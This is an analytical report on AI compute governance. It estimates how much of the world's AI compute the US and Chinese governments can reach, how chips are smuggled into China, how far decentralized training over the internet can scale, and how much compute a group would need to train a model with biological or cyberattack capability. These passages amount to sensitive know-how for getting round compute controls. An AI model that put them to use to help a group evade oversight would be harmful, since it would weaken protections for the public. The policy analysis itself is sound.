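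*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three levels of control: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which countries the data centres' owners come from, and which countries' companies supplied the chips. It covers nine leading public cloud providers with about 70% of the global market, using a method from an earlier survey of cloud regions, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins). Research from the Oxford Internet Institute, where Lehdonvirta and Wu work, found that only 34 countries host any public AI compute and only 24 have access to compute suitable for training, according to Deloitte. Most of these countries depend on clouds or chips that a few foreign companies control.

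Surveys of public clouds show where a customer could rent chips, but they miss private clusters such as Meta's. Counting the countries that host cloud regions also gives a small region the same weight as a huge one.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examines 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value, a rough proxy for computing capacity. If a country builds data centres at home, the US government may therefore also have authority over the company running them.

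Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find a similar mismatch across the whole AI supply chain, which they divide into 137 elements. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine recorded positions, but activity on Swiss soil accounts for only one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four through its territory. They warn that having a headquarters or a factory in a country does not prove that its government has control.

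ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, shows how the levels can conflict. It rents AI compute from Oracle, reportedly in data centres outside China. The US government can give orders to Oracle, the host country to whoever runs the building, and the Chinese government to ByteDance. As of early 2026, US export controls allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips abroad. So the US government had authority over Oracle but no general rule requiring it to refuse such business, much like its position with internet companies in Farrell and Newman's account.

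### How much could one government reach?

The newest breakdown by location, based on customs records, comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They report that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The figure for China includes chips made there.

Other counts give a similar share for the United States but not for China. In the list of AI supercomputers that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled, the United States had about three-quarters of total performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. That list is far from complete, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the list's Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little. In the ownership data, Chinese companies have just over 5%. The most reasonable single figure for China is 10%, but the true share could easily be a few points higher or lower.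 Smuggled chips would add 1.5 to 8 points to the ownership figure, which could explain the whole gap between it and 10%.

Very large sites are distributed even more unevenly. Liang (2026) reports that only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres were in China as of July 2026. Those 60 sites, some of them still under construction, had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, equal to roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Most chips are therefore outside these giant data centres.

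One way to estimate the US share of the world's AI compute is to add up what American companies own. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla had about 79% at the end of 2025. The true figure is higher because some of the smaller neoclouds are American too.

The other method starts from location. If 72% of compute is in the United States and 10% is in China, then 18% is elsewhere. Suppose American companies operate 48% of that, as they do in the dataset of foreign projects. Then the US government could reach

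72% + 0.48 × 18% ≈ 81%.

The two results are close, although they use different data and cover different periods. Even if American companies ran every data centre outside China, the location method would put the US share at only 90%. The US government acting alone could therefore reach about 80% of the world's AI compute, or somewhat more. The Chinese government could reach about 10%. Every other government could reach only the part of the remaining 18% that is on its own soil, and American companies operate much of that 18%.

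If the United States and China acted together, they could reach 91% of AI compute as measured by location. Measured by ownership, they could reach 84%, with American owners holding 79% and Chinese companies 5%, not counting smuggled chips. China's help would therefore add only 5 to 10 percentage points to the American share, but it would cut the compute left out of reach by a quarter to a half. A group refused by the large providers would turn to what remained, which at the end of 2025 would still have been about 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents.

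All these shares assume that a government knows about the smaller owners and can legally make them refuse a customer.

### Is concentration rising?

Private companies have displaced governments and universities as the main owners of large AI systems. In the list by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. Governments used to own many of the most powerful machines, but now they have to regulate the companies that own them. Germany, Japan and France, which were leaders in traditional supercomputing, now have only small shares of the total.

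The share of AI compute owned by the five hyperscalers rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The newsletter's figures show a similar rise, from about 60% to two-thirds.

The rise may have stopped. Nvidia said that slightly over half of its data-centre revenue came from hyperscalers in the quarter ending in January 2026, and that other customers were driving its growth. Epoch AI puts the hyperscalers' share at 53% for that quarter, compared with over 55% for the full year. Nvidia also invests in neoclouds, partly so that a few powerful buyers don't dominate its market.

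The hyperscalers' share of total AI compute may have started to slip in the last quarter of 2025. By a rough calculation, they received about two-thirds of the new compute that quarter, slightly less than the 71% they already held. This assumes they bought 53% of Nvidia's output, most of AMD's, and all of Google's and Amazon's own chips. It covers only one quarter, and Google's TPU supply has grown rapidly since.

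The hyperscalers' overall share is unlikely to have changed much in 2026. If companies buy 33 million H100-equivalents during the year, in line with recent growth, the hyperscalers would end the year with 68% of the stock if they bought two-thirds of them, or 74% if they bought three-quarters.

The use of compute, by contrast, is becoming more concentrated. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, much faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute by then, and that the five leading developers together used less than half. In Epoch's illustrative scenario, the top two start with 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the world total each year, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five.

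Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects this sooner, forecasting in Wallstreetcn's *By 2028, most of the world's AI compute belongs to only two companies* that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the available compute by 2028. He expects them to be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, when new chips will do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. At Epoch AI's illustrative growth rates, the two companies would have only about 40% of available compute by late 2028.

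Both companies still rent most of their compute, so their growth leaves less for everyone else to rent but doesn't necessarily concentrate ownership of chips. Epoch AI thinks the two companies are the most likely cause of 2026's tight supply and of a rise of about 30% in hourly GPU prices.

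## How much compute lies outside their reach, and can it be pooled?

The US government acting alone could reach about 80% of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025, the other 20% was about 4 million H100-equivalents. If other governments had helped until only 5% remained out of reach, that would still have been 1 million H100-equivalents, or 1,000 clusters of 1,000 each. By the end of 2026, companies will probably have bought a little over 50 million in total, and 5% of that is about 2.5 million.

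Growth makes the task harder every year, because

amount out of reach = total stock × (1 − controlled share)

If the stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, roughly its recent rate, the controlled share has to rise from 80% to 92% to keep the amount out of reach at 4 million. After another year of the same growth, it has to be nearly 97%. Shares don't usually move that fast. The five hyperscalers gained eight percentage points in almost two years.

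### Who owns the rest?

At the end of 2025, about 3.35 million H100-equivalents belonged neither to the seven largest American owners nor, officially, to Chinese companies. Epoch AI knows of no complete breakdown of this remainder. The table is a rough attempt at one.

| Part of the remainder | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| The 15 largest US and European neoclouds after CoreWeave | under 0.85 |
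| Chips smuggled into China | 0.66 (0.29–1.6) |
| Governments and universities | roughly 0.2 |
| Tesla | 0.12 |
| Others, such as Asian neoclouds and corporate clusters | about 1.5 |

The first row is based on CoreWeave's statement that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds combined, on the assumption that "larger" refers to computing speed. Some of those firms, such as Lambda and Crusoe, are American, so the US government could reach them if it knew which firms to contact.

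Smuggled chips belong in the table because Nvidia recorded them as ordinary sales, mostly to server makers and small Asian cloud companies. The figure for governments and universities comes from the list of AI supercomputers by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues. In early 2025, that list covered about 10% of the world's AI compute. Companies had about 80% of the performance on it, so the public systems listed had about 2% of the world's total. The list must miss some other public systems.

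The last row is the world total minus the other rows, and it is very uncertain. A 10% error in the world total would either more than double it or eliminate it.

Rental marketplaces match customers with owners who have spare chips. They have no separate row in the table because most of those chips already appear under their owners. Marketplaces matter because they make small lots of chips easier to find.

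Gaming cards add to this compute. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins for drug research, gives a sense of how much people can gather from scattered machines. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), it peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second, more than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined at the time. That is about what 6,000 H100s achieve in training. Protein simulations also suit scattered computers much better than AI training does.

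### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the best-studied way that chips end up outside a government's reach even when the government can control the company that sells them. Nvidia is subject to US law, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but many of Nvidia's chips have reached China anyway.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips in 2023, or possibly a few thousand. Its later report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that the number for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

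To get this range, the CNAS researchers modelled two smuggling routes. Smugglers either buy small lots from resellers in other countries or set up cloud companies that buy chips in bulk and pass on a portion. The researchers drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, including the number of such companies and the size of their orders, and looked at the spread of the totals, so the result is an extrapolation from known cases. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock that sellers mentioned implied about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers consider these data patchy and probably unreliable.

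Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total compute smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 combined, using evidence on both the chips diverted and the chips resold. Indictments and press investigations had alleged that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up, assuming that investigators had detected about a quarter of all smuggling, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

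At the other end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (usually between 200 and 12,000) and allowed for deals that bypassed these sellers, which gave 700,000. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The agreement between the methods is only mildly reassuring, because both have very wide intervals and use some of the same news reports.

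Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. The larger involves servers made by the American company Supermicro. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged three people with conspiring to divert billions of dollars' worth of these servers (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Epoch AI counts this case as 141,000 H100-equivalents, worth $2.5 billion. Prosecutors have explicitly traced only $510 million worth of the servers to China, but they allege that most of the rest went there too.

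The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, with 111,000 H100-equivalents. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and that Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in an audit. Nvidia later said that it had identified substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If none of its chips went missing, the alleged total falls to about 171,000. Epoch AI's estimate would fall by a smaller proportion, since its model already allowed for this possibility.

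Newer evidence suggests the estimate could also be too low. Grunewald cites a press report that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report is based on two people who know her. Some of these may be the same chips as in the other cases. In October 2026 prosecutors charged the owner of a technology company with smuggling restricted servers to China, as the Department of Justice announced in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The owner has not been convicted, and Epoch AI's April estimate could not have included this case.

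Customs records offer a separate check. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 per chip, the average in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap equals roughly 100,000 chips. Some of the gap may not be smuggling, because customs offices sometimes record the same shipment differently. But Malaysia is only one route. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) traced others through public records, including purchases by Chinese universities.

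Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used to say there was no evidence that chips were being diverted to China. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into the country (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. He also described Fleet Intelligence, new software that helps Nvidia locate its chips. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want them to look inside some boxes.

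Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This is defensible as a share of the world's compute, since 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the stock at the end of 2025. But they would be enough for 660 clusters of the size the engineers in the earlier example want.

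### Chips that exist and chips a group could get

The engineers could not get most of the chips that are out of a government's reach. Smuggled chips, for instance, are expensive. One smuggler reportedly handled an order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip, about twice the usual price. At that rate, 1,000 chips would cost $50 million. Renting chips for the 694,000 chip-hours the engineers need would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a small group would almost certainly rent.

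Some smaller providers rent on a large scale to customers that worry the US government. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald notes that this is generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, complained about such remote access in his opening statement (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). But Alibaba is large and well known, and a provider that rents to it might still turn away an unknown group with an odd request.

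A rough calculation shows how quickly the number shrinks. Suppose that of the 4 million H100-equivalents out of US reach, half are for rent, a tenth of those are free at any one time, and a tenth of the free ones are in well-connected lots of at least 1,000. That leaves

4,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 20,000

or 20 clusters. If one owner in ten would accept the engineers, they would have two to choose from. These fractions are guesses, and the market was tighter in 2026, so the true number could be zero. It could also be far more than two, and the engineers need only one.

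### Why slow links limit training

If nobody will rent the engineers 1,000 chips in one place, they might try to combine small lots from many places. But chips working on the same model have to keep exchanging results. In ordinary training, each machine holds a copy of the model, processes its own batch of data, and works out how the parameters should change. The machines then combine these changes so that every copy stays the same. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that chips do this several times a second. Inside a data centre, special cables carry the traffic. Internet links carry roughly 100 to 1,000 times less, according to Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms*.

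Epoch AI's analysis of training over the internet works through an extreme case, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. If each correction takes 32 bits, and each machine has to send and receive a full set over a home connection of 60 megabits a second, one exchange takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 / 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds

or about eight days. Training the model took about 235,000 such exchanges, so the communication alone would take more than 5,000 years.

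The most effective remedy is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each machine trains alone for many batches before it shares the accumulated change. The machines' copies of the model drift apart in the meantime, but the researchers found that this reduced quality only slightly with up to 500 batches between exchanges. Developers can also round each correction to fewer bits, or send only the largest corrections and save the rest for later. Applying these methods one after another would reduce the communication time in the DeepSeek example as follows.

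| Method added | Communication time |
|---|---|
| Exchange after every batch | 5,300 years |
| Exchange after every 500 batches | 11 years |
| Use 4 bits per correction instead of 32 | 16 months |
| Send only a quarter of the corrections | 4 months |

This is only a calculation, because developers haven't tried the full combination on a model this large. A home computer also couldn't hold a copy of one. Pluralis Research, which develops this kind of training, avoids that problem by giving each machine only some of the model's layers. It has trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters this way on a network of volunteers' computers.

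The methods also waste some compute. With DiLoCo, splitting training across eight groups of machines instead of one lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, suits scattered chips better. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training favours the better ones. Machines anywhere can produce the attempts, even with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, using more than 800 groups of machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The scattered machines did about four times as much computing as the ones that updated the model.

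### The largest runs over the internet

Prime Intellect's earlier model, INTELLECT-1, was one of the first large models trained from scratch over the internet. It has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The machines worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronising, so communication took up about 16% of the run. The model performed about as well as a conventionally trained one from the same period that used similar compute, so the slow links don't seem to have hurt its performance much.

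At the end of 2025, the largest finished runs of this kind, which also included models from Pluralis Research and Nous Research, had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Covenant AI had a larger run under way, training a model with 72 billion parameters on its Templar network. If that model was also trained on 1 trillion tokens, the run would have needed about 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

All of these runs are smaller than the 10^24 FLOP run that the engineers could complete with 1,000 H100s in 29 days. The same chips could do all of INTELLECT-1's computing in less than two days. Pooling therefore hadn't yet given anyone more compute than a single medium-sized cluster could. The Templar network was faster than its predecessors, at about 9 × 10^17 operations a second, roughly what 2,250 H100s achieve in ordinary training. A hidden group would also find it hard to recruit helpers on that scale without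 attracting attention.

Large companies can train a model across several sites much more easily than a community can over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of such methods, treats the two separately. A run spread over one company's data centres remains under that company's control. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. A government could still stop that run by giving orders to the owner.

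### Is the gap closing?

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs over the internet at the end of 2025 used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest conventional runs, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

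Network links between sites probably won't prevent pooling. Epoch AI calculates that sending fewer and smaller corrections would have let INTELLECT-1's developers train a model eight times larger. Training data grows in proportion to model size, so that run would have used about 64 times as much compute. Communicating while the chips are still computing could raise that another fourfold, to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

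The source of the chips is less clear. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as it took to train GPT-4. A comparison with Bitcoin gives a higher estimate. Its participants have built about $30 billion of equipment without a central owner, and the same money spent on AI chips and data centres could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin pays people directly for their computing, and a training network would need to offer a comparable reward.

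Epoch AI concludes that training runs over the internet could grow 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their current growth could last three to six years. That seems too long, because at 20-fold a year they would reach the lower limit in about 16 months and the upper one in just under three years. By the time they reached the upper limit, frontier runs would have grown nearly 100-fold and would still be about 20 times larger than internet runs. Cheaper chips would raise the limits somewhat, perhaps doubling the upper one over that time. Epoch AI's broader conclusion, that internet training won't catch up this decade, therefore looks right.

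But a group can do harm without catching up with the frontier, so pressure on providers fails once a pooled network can supply the compute it needs. Even Epoch AI's lower limit of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP is 20 times the compute the engineers had planned for their run.

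## How much compute does it take to train a dangerous model from scratch?

By late 2026, a group training a model from scratch would probably need between 3 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to match the first general-purpose models that developers treated as dangerous. That is three to ten times what the engineers in the earlier example planned to use. They would have to run their 1,000 H100s for three to ten months instead of one, which would cost about $4 million to $14 million.

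The range is rough, partly because the compute used to train a model doesn't by itself determine how dangerous the model is. A model that explains standard laboratory methods adds little to what a virologist knows, but it might help a beginner. A model that finds software flaws is less useful to attackers if defenders have already used a similar model to find and fix the same flaws. The danger therefore depends on the model's capabilities, who uses it and what defences exist, and it can change even if the model stays the same.

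One way to estimate the compute needed to train a dangerous model is to start from developers' own judgments of risk. Large AI companies test their models before release and publish many of the results in reports called system cards. An analyst can take the first model that its developer treated as having crossed a risk threshold, estimate how much compute went into training it, and look for later models that match it with less. The lowest amount found is an upper limit on the compute required, since another developer might need even less.

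### Biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. OpenAI made a similar judgment about GPT-5 that August. Both companies called these decisions precautions, and neither had proof that its model could provide such help.

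Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 still has several weaknesses that kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, below CB-2, and these limit how well it can replace scarce human experts.

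Safeguards also affect how dangerous a model is in practice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the company released the model in two forms. Both come from the same training run, but the version for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks. A group that trained its own model could leave such safeguards out.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed how much compute it used to train these models, so the table uses Epoch AI's estimates and its labels for how reliable they are. The table also gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

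| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Basis for the figure | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Unknown | No estimate | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Outside estimate, "speculative" | 150 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | Outside estimate, "likely" | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Outside estimate, "likely" | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Outside estimate, "likely" | 148 |

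The last three are open-weight models from Chinese companies. All three scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4, and Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with perhaps an eleventh of the compute. The uncertainty on each score is several points, so these small differences mean little. But the scores suggest that by early 2026, about 5 × 10^24 FLOP was enough to match the general ability of the models that first worried their developers.

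General ability is only a proxy for biological ability, because a developer can make a model weaker in dangerous subjects by choosing what to train it on. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes that model's relative weakness in biology and cyberattacks partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. A group that wanted a dangerous model could deliberately train it on those subjects, and might then need less compute than the table suggests.

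The models trained with less compute may also have relied partly on models trained with more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can save a lot of compute through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A group that did this would not really be starting from scratch, and its own compute total would leave out what someone else had used to train the first model.

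### How much did those models help beginners?

The best evidence on whether the warnings about the 2025 models were justified comes from a randomised trial run from June to August 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Half the participants could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

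The main test was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group. This difference was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

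So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect on beginners is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't distinguish a moderate effect from none.

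Some of the difficulty came from how people used the models. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments to use. People with more training might have noticed the errors or asked better questions, but the trial didn't include such people. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real project would be harder.

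Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and it is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The best model in the trial was GPT-5, which scores 150 on the ECI and was available to participants only for the last two of the eight weeks. By September 2026 the leading models scored 164 to 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That gain of 14 to 16 points is about twice the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but nobody knows how much of it would carry over to laboratory work.

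The trial is more informative about a small group training its own model. With about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the group could train a model about as capable overall as those in the trial, which gave beginners modest help at most. A model that made beginners much more likely to succeed would probably need more compute or better training data, but the available figures don't show how much more.

### Cyberattacks

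GPT-5.3-Codex, released later, in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability, again as a precaution.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with frontier models. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and also tested them on simulated computer networks. One simulation required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

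The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on the short tasks, but on that 32-step attack it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on the long attack. These networks had no defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

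Epoch AI gives no compute figure for GLM-5 or GLM-5.1, the versions before GLM-5.2. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro the calculation is straightforward, because *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) discloses that the model uses 49 billion parameters for each token and that DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

This leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and carry out tasks. About 10^25 FLOP is therefore a reasonable estimate of the compute needed by mid-2026 to come close to the first model that OpenAI classed as High for cyber capability. The figure may already be too high. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a smaller model trained on 45 trillion tokens, with at most 16 billion parameters active for each, which comes to about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek found that before post-training this model was about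 as good as V4-Pro on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, though those tests don't cover cyberattacks.

The strongest closed models are now well beyond that level. When Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the leading closed models.

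The amount of compute used to train the best closed models is unknown. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test it reported, but saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack. If a government worries only about capabilities at that level or above, 10^25 FLOP may be too low.

### What DeepSeek-V3 really cost

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, is the best-known example of cheap training. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

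6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Nearly all of this went to pretraining, the first stage, which ran on 2,048 chips for just under two months.

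These numbers, which some people doubted, are consistent with each other. Dividing the FLOP by the pretraining hours gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, a normal speed for an H100. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately estimated 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours from general formulas. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, and performed no better.

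DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only the rent on chips for the final training run. It leaves out earlier research and test runs, staff and data. DeepSeek also had its own cluster, and 2,048 such chips would cost about $50 million at $25,000 each. A company trying to invent a better method would have to pay for many experiments, some of which would fail. A group copying DeepSeek could rent chips and use its published methods to skip some of those experiments. Its total cost might be a few times $5.6 million, though it would still need engineers who could make the run work.

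The original DeepSeek-V3 was also much weaker than the models that developers treated as dangerous. It scored 133 on the ECI, ten points below Claude Opus 4. DeepSeek kept improving the same line of models, and a year later DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146. Epoch AI estimates that total training compute had grown by only 27%, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Most of the improvement must have come from better post-training and data, so a group with the right methods can improve a model far more than the extra compute alone would.

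DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a comparable model from 2026, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. That took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training, three quarters as much as the original V3. If post-training added another 27%, the total would be about 3.2 × 10^24. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash matched GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, fairly closely on reasoning when given plenty of time. It scored lower than V4-Pro on knowledge and on the hardest long tasks. The reasoning result is the main reason the low end of the range is near 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

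A small company can manage a run of nearly this size. Arcee AI, an American firm with 30 employees, trained Trinity Large in early 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, reports that the model uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to VentureBeat, the run took 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and Arcee committed $20 million to it, nearly half the money the company had raised. That is more than $12 per chip-hour, so the $20 million probably covered much more than chip rental, and it is a better guide than DeepSeek's figure to what a newcomer would spend.

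For now, any of these runs would need a data centre, because even Trinity Large took about twice as much compute as the largest training run completed by the end of 2025 on computers connected over the internet.

### Specialised biological models

Some AI models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of text. They can predict what a mutation will do or propose new sequences. Many need far less compute than a chatbot, because they don't have to learn languages, programming or general knowledge, and because the available biological data is much smaller than the internet.

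Evo, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and Stanford University released in 2024, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training it took roughly 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could do in about nine hours. Its successor, Evo 2, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Both FLOP totals are calculated from the published parameter and token counts. The largest biological models therefore now use nearly as much compute as some general-purpose models that were cheap to train.

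In 2025 researchers used versions of these models to design new viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory. A model can therefore do useful work on viruses even if it was trained with several hundred times less compute than a general-purpose model like those in the table. But designing a sequence is only part of making a weapon. The researchers were experts with a laboratory, and a beginner couldn't learn how to run a laboratory from these models.

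Training data matters at least as much as compute here. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect people, other animals and plants, to make the model less useful for designing such viruses. Since the compute is easy to get, restricting the most dangerous data is probably a more promising safeguard than asking cloud companies to refuse customers.

A 2023 US executive order accounted for this difference. It required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23, a thousand times lower. The original Evo would have fallen below even the lower threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

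### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total.

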